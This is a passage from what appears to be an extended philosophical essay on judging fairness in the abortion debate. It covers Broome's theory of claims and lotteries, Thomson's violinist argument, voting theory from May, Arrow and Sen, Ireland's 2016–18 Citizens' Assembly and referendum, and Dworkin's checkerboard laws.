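Broome's main argument for his theory is that it explains when and why lotteries are fair. Suppose two patients have equal claims to a single kidney. A doctor who gives it to one of them outright treats equal claims unequally. If she tosses a coin, one patient still goes without, but both had the same chance, so she has treated them equally in one respect. Broome therefore thinks that a lottery is fairer than choosing outright but less than perfectly fair. On his view, throwing the kidney away would be perfectly fair, but the doctor shouldn't do that, because saving a life matters more than the loss of fairness. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, likewise argues that the only fair way to choose between saving one person and saving five is to toss a coin, but that one should save the five anyway.

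Unequal claims are harder to settle fairly. Hooker imagines that one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger. If a life is a thousand times more important than a finger, a weighted lottery would give the second person roughly a 1/1000 chance. Hooker sees no reason to take even that risk, and doesn't think it unfair to give the medicine to the first person outright.

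Piller replies that a weighted lottery can be a fair procedure and still have an unfair result. Suppose two people finish a shared task early and one of them can go home. If one did 51% of the work and the other 49%, it would be quite unfair to give the second person no chance, and only slightly unfair if she won. If the split was 90% to 10%, it would be seriously unfair if the second person won, and denying her a small chance would be a small unfairness by comparison. Piller concludes that Broome's theory recommends lotteries only when claims are close in strength, so Broome can agree with Hooker about the finger.

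Others weigh fairness against other values differently. Wu considers a kidney that would give a young patient nineteen more years and an old patient one, and suggests that the extra years outweigh any fairness a lottery would add. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, argues that the fairness of the outcome always takes priority over the fairness of a lottery. On this ranking, the person who did 51% of the work would presumably go home every time. Piller and Broome find that implausible, and it does seem harsh to the person who did 49%.

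Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2014), in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths of Claims*, argue that it is almost impossible to calculate the right weights. Someone who will lose an arm without the medicine has a stronger claim than someone who will lose a finger, but it is hard to say how much stronger. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, replies that only relative strengths matter. If two patients will both die without the medicine, a doctor can give them equal chances without putting a number on either claim. Sharadin adds that the objection would also rule out dividing money in proportion to claims, which requires the same information and which even critics of weighted lotteries accept. Sharadin also thinks that measuring claims is not part of a theory of fairness. Piller thinks there may be only a rough range, and would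 put the claim of the person who will lose an arm at between 75% and 98% of the total.

These replies save the theory, but they are less help to anyone who has to apply it. A legislator who knows only that a woman's claim is between a third and three times as strong as the foetus's cannot tell whose claim should prevail.

### Who has a claim, and to what?

Tomlin (2012), in *On Fairness and Claims*, raises a more serious difficulty, which comes before any measuring. If fairness is the proportional satisfaction of claims, it cannot help us decide who has which claims, judge whether people have the claims they should, or distribute things to which nobody yet has a claim. Nor could anyone have a claim to fair treatment itself. In one of Tomlin's examples, a father takes his older daughter to the zoo but not his younger one. The girl next door doesn't go either, but only the younger daughter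 has a complaint. To explain why, Broome has to find a claim that she has and the neighbour lacks, and the obvious candidate is a claim to the same treatment as her sister.

Defenders of Broome can accept part of this. Piller acknowledges that the theory is incomplete because it doesn't explain where claims come from. That limit is reasonable when everyone knows who lent money to whom, but in the abortion dispute it leaves out the question that divides the two sides.

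The theory also leaves open what people have a claim to. Piller asks whether young patients should have priority over old ones for scarce treatment. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young have the stronger claim. If sick people have a claim to medical attention, age makes no difference. Wintein and Heilmann find the same problem in dividing sales revenue. Anton sells pizzas for 10 and Bernard sells ice creams for 6, and together they sell a combined ticket for 14. Anton sells twice as many of these tickets as Bernard. If each man has a claim to part of the 14, with a strength that depends on his price and his ticket sales, Anton should get 10.77 per ticket and Bernard 3.23. If each has a claim only to part of his own usual price, Anton can't get more than 10, and Bernard gets 4. Neither description of their claims is obviously wrong, and the arithmetic doesn't show which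 one to use.

### Abortion under three assumptions

We can apply Broome's steps to abortion by treating the use of the woman's body for the rest of the pregnancy as the good in dispute. She has a claim to control that use, and the foetus cannot live without it. What fairness requires then depends on what claim, if any, the foetus has.

If the foetus has no claim, no other claim competes with the woman's claim to control her own body. There may still be reasons to protect the foetus, such as Dworkin's idea that human life is sacred, but they are not claims, because nobody owes the foetus anything. A ban leaves the woman's claim unsatisfied while the law respects everyone else's equally strong claim. On Broome's theory, this is unfair to her, and a law permitting abortion is not unfair to the foetus at any stage of pregnancy.

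Suppose the woman's claim has a strength of 6 throughout pregnancy, while the foetus's grows from 1 at ten weeks to 3 at twenty and 6 at thirty. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to find the real ones.) A weighted lottery would give the foetus a 1/7 chance at ten weeks, 1/3 at twenty and 1/2 at thirty. If we follow Piller and let a much stronger claim win outright, the woman's claim prevails early in pregnancy. Towards thirty weeks the claims are too close for either to win outright. If the foetus's claim keeps growing, it eventually prevails, unless something such as a threat to the woman's life strengthens hers.

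This supports a law with a time limit and exceptions, which many countries have, but it doesn't support any particular limit. If the woman's claim had a strength of 3, the two claims would be equal at twenty weeks. People who agree that the foetus's claim grows can therefore still disagree about most of what a legislature has to decide.

Finally, suppose that from conception the foetus has as strong a claim to life as a newborn, and that this includes a claim to what it needs from the pregnancy. A claim to go on living is normally stronger than a claim to avoid even a severe nine-month burden, so the law should ban abortion. The case is harder when the pregnancy threatens the woman's life, because she and the foetus then have equal claims to live. Thomson (1971), in *A Defense of Abortion*, asks whether we should "perhaps flip a coin" or add the woman's right over her body to her right to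 life, so that together they outweigh the foetus's right to life.

Broome's theory has the strange consequence that if the woman and the fetus will both die without an abortion, doing nothing would be perfectly fair, because it treats them alike. Broome could answer, as he does about the kidney, that fairness is not the only thing that matters and that a doctor should save the woman.

### Thomson and the use of another's body

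Thomson's main argument is that even a full right to life does not include a right to whatever one needs to live. She imagines a person who wakes up connected to a famous unconscious violinist whose kidneys have failed. The Society of Music Lovers kidnapped this person because only her blood type matches his, and her kidneys are now doing the work of his. He will recover if she stays connected for nine months and die if she disconnects herself. Thomson thinks it would be very kind of her to stay, but that the violinist's right to life, which is the same as everyone else's, does not give him a right to use her kidneys.

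If Thomson is right, the third assumption supports two different verdicts, because the foetus may have as strong a claim to life as anyone and still have no claim to the woman's body. The objection that abortion kills, and does not merely withhold help, does not answer Thomson, because disconnecting the violinist kills him too. She concludes that a right to life can at most be a right not to be killed unjustly. An opponent who has shown that the foetus is a person must therefore also show that abortion kills it unjustly.

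A better reply is that someone else attached the violinist, a stranger, by force, whereas a woman who has sex voluntarily is partly responsible for the foetus's dependence on her. Boonin (1997), who defends Thomson against this "responsibility objection", describes a woman who continues a pregnancy as generously giving the foetus, at considerable sacrifice, what it needs but has no right to. According to the objection, this is not generosity if she helped to create the need.

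Thomson answers that a person who opens a window on a stuffy day does not give a burglar the right to stay, even if she knows that burglars exist. She also imagines seeds that drift through the air and grow into people if they take root in a carpet. If a householder fits the best available screens and a seed gets in through a defective one, she does not owe the resulting person the use of her house. Thomson admits that a woman's responsibility for her pregnancy might give the foetus a right to her body in some cases, but denies that it always does. It cannot do so after rape.

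The burglar is a weak comparison, because he could have stayed at home and does not need the house to survive. A closer one is a careless driver who destroys a pedestrian's kidneys. Most people would say that she owes him a great deal, but few would let a court take one of her kidneys. An opponent of abortion can argue that if he dies, she has killed him, and that she is still responsible even if he had no right to her kidney. A supporter can answer that the pedestrian was healthy before she hit him, while the foetus was never better off than it is now. The objection still has some force, but it applies best to pregnancies that a couple took no care to avoid, and a law would struggle to identify those.

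Opponents can also appeal to parenthood, since the law makes parents support their children. Thomson thinks parents take on this responsibility when they bring a baby home, and a biological connection alone does not create it. This view is hard to reconcile with making a man pay child support after contraception failed, which many people consider fair. But child support costs him money and does not require the use of his body.

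Thomson does not defend every abortion. She thinks it would be indecent for a woman in her seventh month to have one merely to avoid postponing a trip abroad. She also thinks that nobody has a right to the death of a foetus that can survive removal. So someone who accepts the third assumption and Thomson's argument might support a law that permits early abortion and requires doctors to try to deliver a viable foetus alive.

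### Why neither side would accept a lottery

No one in the abortion dispute proposes a weighted lottery between the woman and the foetus, and they are right not to. Broome's theory might seem to support one, because both may have claims, nobody can divide the good between them, and a lottery would give each a chance.

Each side thinks of its case as what Broome calls a side constraint rather than a claim in his sense, and he does not think that fairness weighs side constraints. Many supporters of abortion rights think that a woman's authority over her body, like the traveller's ownership of the water, directly settles who decides. Many opponents think the same of the foetus's right not to be killed. A woman who believes that the state may not commandeer her body would not feel better treated if the state drew lots first. An opponent would see a lottery as choosing innocent people at random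 to kill.

A lottery also cannot resolve a disagreement about whether someone has a claim. If a judge thinks there is a 50% probability that the foetus has a full claim to life, it does not follow that the foetus has a claim of half strength. That would be too little if the foetus has a full claim and too much if it has none. To agree on a lottery's weights, the two sides would first have to agree on the foetus's moral status, and that agreement would largely remove the need for a lottery.

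### Complaints that do not wait on moral status

One can also use the three assumptions to identify complaints that do not depend on the foetus's status, such as those about biased enforcement, by checking whether a complaint holds under all three.

Suppose a state bans abortion after fifteen weeks. Prosecutors in one district charge every doctor who breaks the law, while prosecutors in the next district never charge anyone. If the foetus has no claim, doctors in the first district risk prison for harmless work that their colleagues do freely. If it has a full claim, foetuses in the second district lack protection that foetuses in the first have. If its claim grows during pregnancy, two foetuses at sixteen weeks have equal claims, but the state protects only one of them. People who hold any of these views can therefore agree that the state is treating like cases differently.

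The two sides will not agree on the remedy, since one wants the strict district to stop enforcing the ban and the other wants the lax district to start. Each may also prefer no remedy to the other's. A person who thinks the ban unjust may prefer patchy enforcement to full enforcement, because some women escape it. She can admit that this is unfair and still think the unfairness is worth it, as Broome does about saving the five.

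A complaint about income passes the test easily when officials treat rich and poor women differently. If the police investigate women who attend public hospitals and ignore those who use private clinics, both sides can object for the same reasons as before. The complaint passes less easily when officials treat everyone alike but rich women can afford to travel to a place where abortion is legal. Both sides might call this unfair, but on behalf of different people. On the first assumption, the ban denies poor women something that they have a claim to and that rich women can still get. On the third, at least if we reject Thomson's argument, neither rich nor poor women have a claim to an abortion, and the unfairness is to the foetuses whose mothers can pay to travel.

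Tomlin's criticism also applies to the woman whom the prosecutor charged after sparing his golf partner's daughter. On Broome's theory, it is not obvious which of her claims the prosecutor failed to satisfy. Broome could say that both women have an equally weak claim to their freedom and that the prosecutor satisfied only one. It seems more natural to say that the charged woman has a claim to be treated like the other, but Tomlin thinks Broome's theory cannot allow such a claim. The theory therefore explains rather awkwardly the complaints that both sides can most easily share.

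Medical exceptions are another example. Two women might have the same dangerous complication under a ban that permits abortion to save a woman's life. One hospital treats its patient at once, and the other waits for its lawyers while its patient gets worse. Anyone who accepts the exception should agree that the second woman has been treated unfairly compared with the first. Some people oppose abortion even to save the woman's life, which Thomson calls "the extreme view". They would think the first hospital acted wrongly, but they could still accept that a state with such an exception should apply it to both women.

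Thomson makes one complaint while granting that the foetus has full moral status. In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York while, according to the account Thomson relied on, thirty-eight people watched or listened and nobody phoned the police. Thomson objected that American law did not require any of them even to make that call, while most states required pregnant women to make an enormous effort for the foetus. She thought that opponents of abortion should campaign for laws requiring everyone to help strangers, or else face a charge of bad faith. This complaint holds under all three assumptions, but it depends on the dispute about parenthood, because an opponent can reject it by saying that a mother is not a stranger to her child.

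Both sides are more likely to accept a complaint about how costs are shared. Broome thinks that when a stronger claim overrides a weaker one, the person with the weaker claim has still not been treated fairly. So even if the foetus's claim should prevail, a woman who must continue a pregnancy gives up something she had a claim to, and she bears nearly all of the burden of protecting a life that the state says everyone should value. She can fairly ask the father and the taxpayer to cover her medical care and lost wages. Opponents of abortion can agree and still support a ban. Supporters of abortion rights can agree too, although they will deny that any payment makes up for being forced to continue a pregnancy.

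## Judge a vote

People who cannot agree on whose claim is stronger may still agree to vote. They may then be able to judge whether the voting rule is fair without agreeing about abortion. Social choice theorists do this by listing conditions that a fair rule should meet and working out which rules meet them.

### Majority rule for two options

Suppose voters are choosing between banning abortion and permitting it, and each may vote for either option or abstain. A voting rule is anonymous if it counts all voters alike, so that the result stays the same when two people swap ballots. It is neutral, in the technical sense, if it treats both options alike, so that the winner switches when everyone switches sides. It is positively responsive if an option that is tied or ahead wins when one voter moves towards it. Kenneth May proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for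 Simple Majority Decision* (1952) that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets these three conditions and always gives a result, which may be a tie.

The University of Georgia lecture *May's Theorem* illustrates the proof with seven voters. Three people vote for the ban, three vote against it and one abstains. Suppose the rule makes the ban the winner. If all six who voted switch sides, neutrality requires the ban to lose. But each side still has three votes and only the voters on each side have changed, so anonymity requires the ban to win again. A rule that satisfies both conditions must therefore make the original vote a tie. If the person who abstained then votes for the ban, positive responsiveness requires it to win by four to three. The same reasoning extends to larger majorities.

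Florida's 60% rule, under which an abortion-rights measure failed with 57% of the vote, violates neutrality. If every voter had switched sides, 57% would have supported the existing law, and it would have won again. The rule does satisfy anonymity, so a supporter of the measure cannot say that her vote counted for less because of who she was, but she can say that the rule favoured the existing law. One could defend that by arguing that constitutions should be hard to change, but the defence would have to apply equally when her side has won and its opponents need 60% to undo the result.

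May's conditions also leave out how much people care. A woman who might need an abortion next year has one vote, and so does a man with a mild opinion. Giving extra votes to those with more at stake would not help much here, because an opponent of abortion will say that the foetus has the most at stake.

### Three options, three winners

Majority rule is less straightforward when there are more than two options. For example, 100 voters might have to choose between a ban, a 15-week limit and a limit at viability, when a foetus could survive outside the womb.

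| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Ban | 15-week limit | Viability limit |
| 35 | Viability limit | 15-week limit | Ban |
| 25 | 15-week limit | Viability limit | Ban |

Under plurality voting, the ban wins because it has the most first choices, 40, although the other 60 voters rank it last. A runoff between the top two eliminates the 15-week limit. Its 25 supporters move to the viability limit, which beats the ban by 60 to 40. If voters compare the options in pairs, the 15-week limit beats the ban by 60 to 40 and the viability limit by 65 to 35.

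All three rules treat voters alike, and none favours an option by name. Supporters of each law can therefore point to a rule that meets both conditions and makes their law win. Anyone who chooses the rule after seeing the rankings is also choosing which law wins.

There are still reasons to prefer one rule to another. The ban wins under plurality only because the 15-week limit is on the ballot and splits the ban's opponents. The viability limit wins the runoff only because the ban is on the ballot. Without the ban, the 15-week limit would win by 65 to 35. The runoff also rewards voters for misstating their preferences. If eight supporters of the ban pretended to prefer the 15-week limit, that limit would reach the runoff with 33 first choices against the ban's 32 and then win, giving those eight voters their second choice instead of their third. Comparing pairs avoids both problems in this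 example, though a critic could fairly reply that it selects the law with the fewest first-choice supporters.

Pairwise voting can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose the rankings are these:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Ban | 15-week limit | Viability limit |
| 35 | 15-week limit | Viability limit | Ban |
| 25 | Viability limit | Ban | 15-week limit |

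The last group might think the law should draw its line at conception or at viability, and that nothing important happens at fifteen weeks. The ban now beats the 15-week limit by 65 to 35, the 15-week limit beats the viability limit by 75 to 25, and the viability limit beats the ban by 60 to 40. Whichever law passes, a majority would prefer another. If a legislature votes between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the law without breaking any rule.

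### What Arrow proved

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can avoid every difficulty of this kind. He showed that no rule for combining voters' rankings of three or more options into a single group ranking can meet four conditions at once. The rule must produce a consistent ranking, with no cycles, whatever the voters' rankings are. It must satisfy the Pareto principle. It must rank any two options only by how voters rank those two. And there must be no dictator, meaning a voter whose preferences prevail whatever the others think.

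This is why reformers never find a voting system that nobody can criticise. Pairwise majority voting sometimes produces cycles, and plurality voting lets a third option affect the ranking of the other two. But Arrow did not show that votes are meaningless, that all rules are equally bad, or even that every rule is unfair to somebody. A rule can violate the condition about third options and still treat every voter alike, because that condition concerns the coherence of the group's ranking.

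The theorem also requires a rule to work for any combination of opinions. According to Wikipedia's *Arrow's impossibility theorem*, majority rule satisfies the other conditions if we drop that requirement. This holds only when the opinions do not produce cycles. The economist Duncan Black had shown that cycles cannot arise if the options lie along a line, here from strict to permissive, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. The first table fits this pattern and the second does not. Many people's views on time limits probably fit it, so Arrow's theorem is not much of an objection to an ordinary vote on time limits.

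### Whose business is it?

A majority can also vote on things that may be none of its business. Amartya Sen found that a minimal liberal right can conflict with the Pareto principle over such choices. In his 1970 example, as Pedro Schwartz retells it in an essay for Econlib, two men, Prude and Lewd, have views about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd be corrupted further. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it. His second choice is to read it himself, and he thinks it would be a waste if nobody did.

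Sen's liberal condition gives at least two people the final say over at least one choice each, where the outcomes differ only in something personal to the chooser. Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, and that choice is his, so society must rank "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". Lewd would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, and that choice is his, so society must rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto principle requires society to rank them that way too. These rankings form a cycle, so each outcome ranks below another.

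Sen thought that the real protection for freedom lay in "developing values and preferences that respect each other's privacy and personal choices". Schwartz prefers property rights. If Lewd owns the only copy of the book, he can sell it unread to Prude, who can lock it away. Sugden (1985), in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, objects that Sen mischaracterised liberty, and *Rights and Social Choice* (1987) also denies that there is a paradox. Robert Nozick had argued that rights do not rank outcomes. Each person decides the matters he has a right to decide, and society chooses only among the remaining possibilities. On that view, Lewd reads the book, Prude doesn't, and neither man's wishes about what the other reads count unless they make a deal.

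Nozick's answer seems right for library books, where nobody doubts whose choice it is. A related proposal is not to count nosy preferences. Ronald Dworkin called preferences about what other people do or receive "external", and argued that including them corrupts the promise to count everyone equally. If my neighbours' opinions of how I should live affect what I get, I do worse simply because they think less of me or my way of life. The economist John Harsanyi at first wanted to exclude malicious preferences, such as sadism and envy, and later all external preferences.

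In a vote on abortion, this filter would decide the result before any debate. If a pregnancy is the woman's business alone, the filter removes nearly every vote for a ban, since few people support a ban because of its effect on their own lives. It also removes the votes of men and older women who support abortion rights for other people's benefit. Most of the remaining votes come from women who might want an abortion, and they will mostly vote to permit it. But if the foetus is a person, its interest in staying alive is as personal as any, and the filter must count it.

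Dworkin could use the filter consistently because he had already concluded that an early foetus has no interests. People who reject that conclusion have no reason to accept the filter's results. Sen's condition has the same limitation. It gives the woman the final say only if ending and continuing her pregnancy differ solely in something personal to her, which her opponents deny.

Harsanyi's narrower filter is more useful, because both sides could accept it. They could agree to ignore a man who wants a ban because he enjoys seeing young women punished, and another who wants abortion easily available because he hopes fewer children will be born to an ethnic minority he despises. Ballot papers don't record motives, though, so the filter is a better guide for judging a campaign than for counting votes.

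### Equal votes and the people who lose

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that an equal vote can make a decision fair to the people who lose it. People who disagree about rights still have to live under the same laws. They can't choose a decision procedure by asking which one gives the right answers, because each side would choose the procedure most likely to agree with it. Majority voting gives each person's opinion the most weight it can have if all opinions count equally, so the winners can tell a loser that nobody's opinion counted for more than hers.

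Waldron applied this to abortion in arguing against letting courts strike down laws. He argued that judges also disagree about rights and settle their disagreements by voting, so a court still decides by vote, only with fewer voters. He also thought that British MPs had discussed the moral question more fully in the debates that led to the 1967 Abortion Act than the US Supreme Court had in *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that established a national right to abortion.

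Thomas Christiano bases a similar argument on equality. A society should treat its members as equals in a way that they can see. Since people are biased towards their own interests and often misunderstand other people's, a person can't see that she is treated as an equal if someone else's judgment prevails over hers, but she can see that she has an equal vote, even when she thinks the resulting law is unjust. If she then defies the law because she is sure she is right, she puts her own judgment above everyone else's.

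These arguments give someone who lost the vote a reason to think that her fellow citizens treated her fairly as a voter. They don't give her a reason to think the law is right, and neither Waldron nor Christiano claims that they do. They also don't always settle which voting rule to use, since all three rules in the 100-voter example gave people equal votes.

The argument is weaker for a group that always loses. If the same 60% outvote the same 40% on everything, the smaller group has equal votes but no influence. Some social choice theorists therefore use fairness conditions that give each group something in proportion to its size. *Pushing the Limits of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, by the computer scientist Nisarg Shah, illustrates one of these conditions, "the core", with city budgets. When residents vote on how to spend public money, no group should be able to do better by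 taking its proportional share and spending it separately. The outcome is harder to divide when a runaway trolley will kill five people unless it is diverted to kill one. In that case, the core requires diverting the trolley with a probability of exactly 5/6. For an abortion law, the equivalent would presumably be a lottery giving the 40% a 40% chance of getting their way. Neither side would accept that, for the same reasons that count against a lottery between the woman and the foetus.

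Christiano accepts that a majority has less authority over a minority that loses on nearly every issue. Most opponents of abortion in Ireland, and most supporters of it in Idaho, are not in that position, because they sometimes win on taxes or schools. But winning on schools hardly makes up for a law that someone thinks permits killing or forces women to give birth. A better answer to the losers is that they can try again and might win. People who lose repeatedly tend to think less of the procedure, whether or not it is fair.

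A more basic problem is that a vote can affect people who have no vote. Beat 102 103's *Citizen's Assembly hears from both sides of the abortion debate* reports that Íde Nic Mathúna of the Irish anti-abortion group Youth Defence thought it "farcical" to ask a group of people to decide whether others should have a right to life. A supporter of abortion rights could say the same about a vote on what happens inside a woman's body. Equal votes can make a decision fair among the voters, but they don't by themselves make it fair to the other people it affects.

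Children cannot vote either, and adults make laws about them. But children can usually rely on their parents to speak for them, while a foetus's interests may conflict with those of the woman carrying it. Letting someone cast a vote for each foetus would add votes for a ban and assume that the foetus has the standing of a citizen. The objection that foetuses have no say applies to every possible procedure, including decisions by judges, bishops or legislators, so it is not a reason to prefer a court to a referendum.

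### Ireland's Citizens' Assembly

Irish politicians and voters faced most of these problems between 2016 and 2018. A 1983 referendum had added the Eighth Amendment to the constitution as Article 40.3.3. The amendment recognised "the right to life of the unborn", with due regard to the equal right to life of the mother. Only another referendum could remove it. Before calling one, the government asked 99 members of the public, chaired by the judge Mary Laffoy, to recommend what to do.

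According to *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2020), the polling company Red C recruited the members of this Citizens' Assembly door to door, filling quotas for sex, age, social class and region. It excluded anyone who had campaigned on one of the Assembly's topics or intended to, but did not try to match the range of public opinion on abortion.

The members spent five weekends on the subject. Laffoy later told a committee of the Oireachtas (2017), the Irish parliament, that they had heard from 25 experts, 17 advocacy and other groups, and six women affected by the amendment. The public sent more than 13,000 submissions. In the Citizens' Assembly (2017) transcript of the final weekend, Laffoy says the Assembly had deliberately begun "with the facts" and had not given each side equal time, except when the advocacy groups spoke.

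Members then voted in secret. According to the Citizens' Assembly (2017) record, they decided by 79 to 12 not to keep Article 40.3.3 in full, by 50 to 39 to replace or amend it instead of deleting it, and by 51 to 38 to replace it with a provision letting parliament legislate on abortion. The next day they voted on thirteen possible grounds for abortion. The draft ballot had listed eight, and members had asked for more. Every ground won a majority of those who gave an opinion, from 99% for a real and substantial physical risk to the woman's life to 72% for socio-economic reasons. The last item, abortion with no restriction as to reasons, won 64%.

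That 64% depends on how one counts the votes. On the last item, 29 members voted "never", 25 would allow abortion up to 12 weeks, 23 up to 22 weeks and four at any stage, while six gave no opinion. "Never" had the most votes and would have won under plurality voting. But Laffoy (2017), in *Explanation of Wording on Draft Ballot 4B*, told members before they voted that the three permissive answers would count together against "never", which therefore lost by 52 to 29. The sociologist Evelyn Mahon, in newDemocracy's *Citizens Assembly abortion voting more nuanced than it first appeared* (2017), includes the six members without an opinion in the total, which reduces the 64% to almost 60%.

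Adding the permissive answers together was fairer than plurality would have been. Members knew in advance that this would be done, and someone who wanted a limit of 22 weeks would presumably have preferred 12 weeks to "never". If members' opinions did lie along a line from restrictive to permissive, 12 weeks would have beaten "never" by 52 to 29 and 22 weeks by 54 to 27, much as the 15-week limit won every pairwise vote in the first example. The ballots recorded only first choices, so nobody can be certain. Parliament also settled on 12 weeks. Its committee rejected a 22-week limit by 17 votes to 4 (Oireachtas, *Completion of the Examination of the Report and Recommendations*, 2017), and the 2018 Act allows abortion on request up to the 12-week limit.

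On pregnancy after rape, a 22-week limit and no limit tied with 25 votes each, and Laffoy used her casting vote for the 22-week limit. A rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike must leave some ties unbroken, as the seven-voter proof shows, so a real assembly needs something else to break them.

The vote to replace the article instead of deleting it caused more trouble. The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion* reports that some members had voted against deletion because Laffoy had advised that it might create legal uncertainty. One of them was no longer sure the advice was right. Laffoy stood by it, citing a barrister who had addressed the Assembly, and refused to hold the vote again.

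The members who wanted no change may also have decided that ballot. Only two of the 91 people voting gave no opinion, so at least ten of the twelve who had wanted to keep the article must have given one. If they all chose replacement because it was the smaller change, the members who wanted reform were split almost evenly. That would not be unfair, because people who lose the first round of a vote are entitled to a say in the second.

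### The referendum and the complaints

On 25 May 2018, voters approved the change by 1,429,981 to 723,632, on a turnout of 64.13%, according to referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-sixth Amendment of the Constitution Bill 2018*. RTÉ's *Referendum results at a glance* shows that Donegal was the only one of the 40 constituencies to vote No. politicalreform.ie's *Analysis of the abortion (8th amendment) referendum, May 2018* (2018) puts the Yes vote at 42% of the whole electorate. On the same basis the No vote was about 21%, so low turnout does little to help the losing side's case. This was Ireland's sixth referendum on abortion, and it reversed the result of the first, in 1983, which shows that the side that lost then was not a permanent minority.

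Campaigners on both sides had been suspicious of the Assembly from early on. Sinéad Slattery, in *Citizens' Assembly putting the Eighth Amendment on trial*, wrote on behalf of the Pro Life Campaign that the government was using it as a "cynical insurance policy". The Abortion Rights Campaign believed it was "a delaying tactic". Both may have been right about the government's motives, but politicians with bad motives can still set up a fair procedure.

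The complaints about who spoke are more specific. In The Irish Times' *Pro Life Campaign says choice of speakers at Citizens' Assembly not balanced*, Cora Sherlock of the Pro Life Campaign objected that members had not heard from people who thought the amendment had been good for Ireland. She suggested giving a full weekend to their views, including those of parents of children with Down syndrome. She also objected to hearing from the medical director of a British abortion provider. The Irish Times' *Citizens' Assembly chair defends presence of abortion advocates* reports Laffoy's reply that members had asked for that speaker's evidence. Her reply does not address the complaint that the amendment's supporters had not been heard. Supporters did address members later, in March 2017, when one group, Family & Life (2017), used part of its time to say that it had "grave reservations" about the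 whole process.

Supporters of abortion rights saw drawbacks in this kind of balance too. Abortion Rights Campaign's *Unchallenged Claims Made By Anti-Choice Advocacy Groups at Citizens' Assembly* complains that the format let speakers make untruthful statements without correction. A feminist critique, *'Changed Utterly'* (2022), argues that dividing speakers into for and against made abortion look like a controversy when it should have been treated as healthcare. But treating it as ordinary healthcare would have taken a side on the question the members were there to consider. The article makes a stronger point, which doesn't depend on any view of abortion, that migrants had to live under the law but had no part in the Assembly or the decisions that followed.

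The most serious complaint from opponents concerns who the members were. The Irish Catholic's *Inclusion of abortion campaigner on Citizens' Assembly criticised* reports the Pro Life Campaign's claim that one member was an active campaigner, whom the recruiters should have excluded. One person in 99 makes little difference, but a wider imbalance in members' views might. In the third weekend, the first time researchers could ask, Farrell and colleagues found that only 9% of members opposed changing the constitutional position on abortion, compared with 23% of respondents in a national survey taken during the Assembly's work. The researchers suspect that people with conservative views were less willing to join. Undecided members moved towards the liberal side over the following weekends.

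A rough calculation suggests that this did not change the main results. If opponents had been 23% of those voting on the last item instead of 9%, and had all voted "never" while everyone else voted as before, abortion without restriction as to reasons would have won by about 44 to 38 instead of 52 to 29. That is much closer, and the discussions might have gone differently with more opponents in the room. But the Assembly could only make recommendations, and the referendum gave every voter a say on the constitution. Voters who knew more about the Assembly were more likely to vote Yes, according to research that Farrell and colleagues cite, although supporters of reform may simply have paid it more attention.

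### Whether the losers accepted it

Will Maule (2018), in *Irish Abortion Referendum Results LIVE*, reported the result for a Christian news site under the line "It remains wrong today". A No voter could believe that and still accept that her side had lost a fair vote. A few people challenged the referendum in court, and de Londras et al. (2018), in *Reforming abortion law*, noted that the change could not take effect until those cases were over. The courts rejected the challenges, and parliament passed the new law that December.

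Experiments give some idea of how this kind of procedure affects people who dislike the outcome. *Scaling up?* (Germann et al., 2022) surveyed 1,309 people in Ireland about decisions that went against them. Respondents thought the process fairer, and were more willing to accept the decision, if a citizens' assembly had taken part, but mainly when the final decision followed its advice. They also thought the process considerably more legitimate when voters made the final decision in a referendum than when parliament did. By these standards the Irish government did well, since it held a referendum and the result broadly matched what the Assembly had recommended.

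The other experiment, with 1,308 participants, is less encouraging. *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* found that even a slight bias in an assembly's membership substantially reduced the gain in legitimacy, and that a larger bias could eliminate it. Neither experiment measured what the No voters of 2018 thought. But if those voters reacted as the participants did, the shortage of opponents among the 99 members would have given them a reason to trust the Assembly less, even if it made no difference to the result.

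## Judge a compromise

When neither side can win outright, or the winning side hesitates to impose everything it wants, legislators may look for an abortion law that gives each side part of what it wants. Some of these compromises seem sensible and others absurd. To judge one, we need to know what makes a compromise sensible or absurd, and whether people who disagree about morality owe each other a compromise at all.

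### A law that goes by year of birth

Ronald Dworkin's *Law's Empire* (1986) describes an absurd, hypothetical abortion law. Half the public thinks that abortion is always wrong, and half thinks that women should always be free to have one. Parliament responds by making abortion a crime for women born in even-numbered years and leaving it legal for women born in odd-numbered years. Dworkin called this a checkerboard law, meaning one that treats like cases differently for no principled reason, so that each side gets part of what it wants. He also imagined a ban on racial discrimination that covered buses but not restaurants. He thought the US Constitution had once contained a real example, the clause that counted three-fifths of a state's slaves when allotting seats in Congress.

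Dworkin judged such laws by their fairness, justice and integrity. He used "fairness" to mean only that each person or group has a roughly equal share of control over what the legislature decides. Justice concerns outcomes, and a decision is unjust if it denies people a liberty, resource or opportunity that the best theory of justice entitles them to. Integrity requires the state to act on one coherent set of principles towards everyone, even when citizens disagree about which principles are right.

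The birth-year law does well on fairness, because half the voters get half of what they want. A woman born in 1990 who calls the law unfair to her is using the word in its wider, ordinary sense. Dworkin thought that justice does not rule the law out either, for reasons Peters sets out in *Foolish Consistency*. Each side believes that the law will prevent about half the injustices that would occur if the other side won. If we can rescue only some of a tyrant's prisoners, justice does not require us to leave them all behind just because luck will decide whom we save. People also don't object merely because legislators voted for something they thought unjust, since people would still object if a computer had produced the law from opinion polls.

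Yet Dworkin expected nearly everyone to reject the law. He concluded that another ideal, integrity, must explain this reaction. The law violates integrity because the state must rely on a principle to let one woman have an abortion and deny the same principle to punish another woman for having one.

### Does justice already condemn it?

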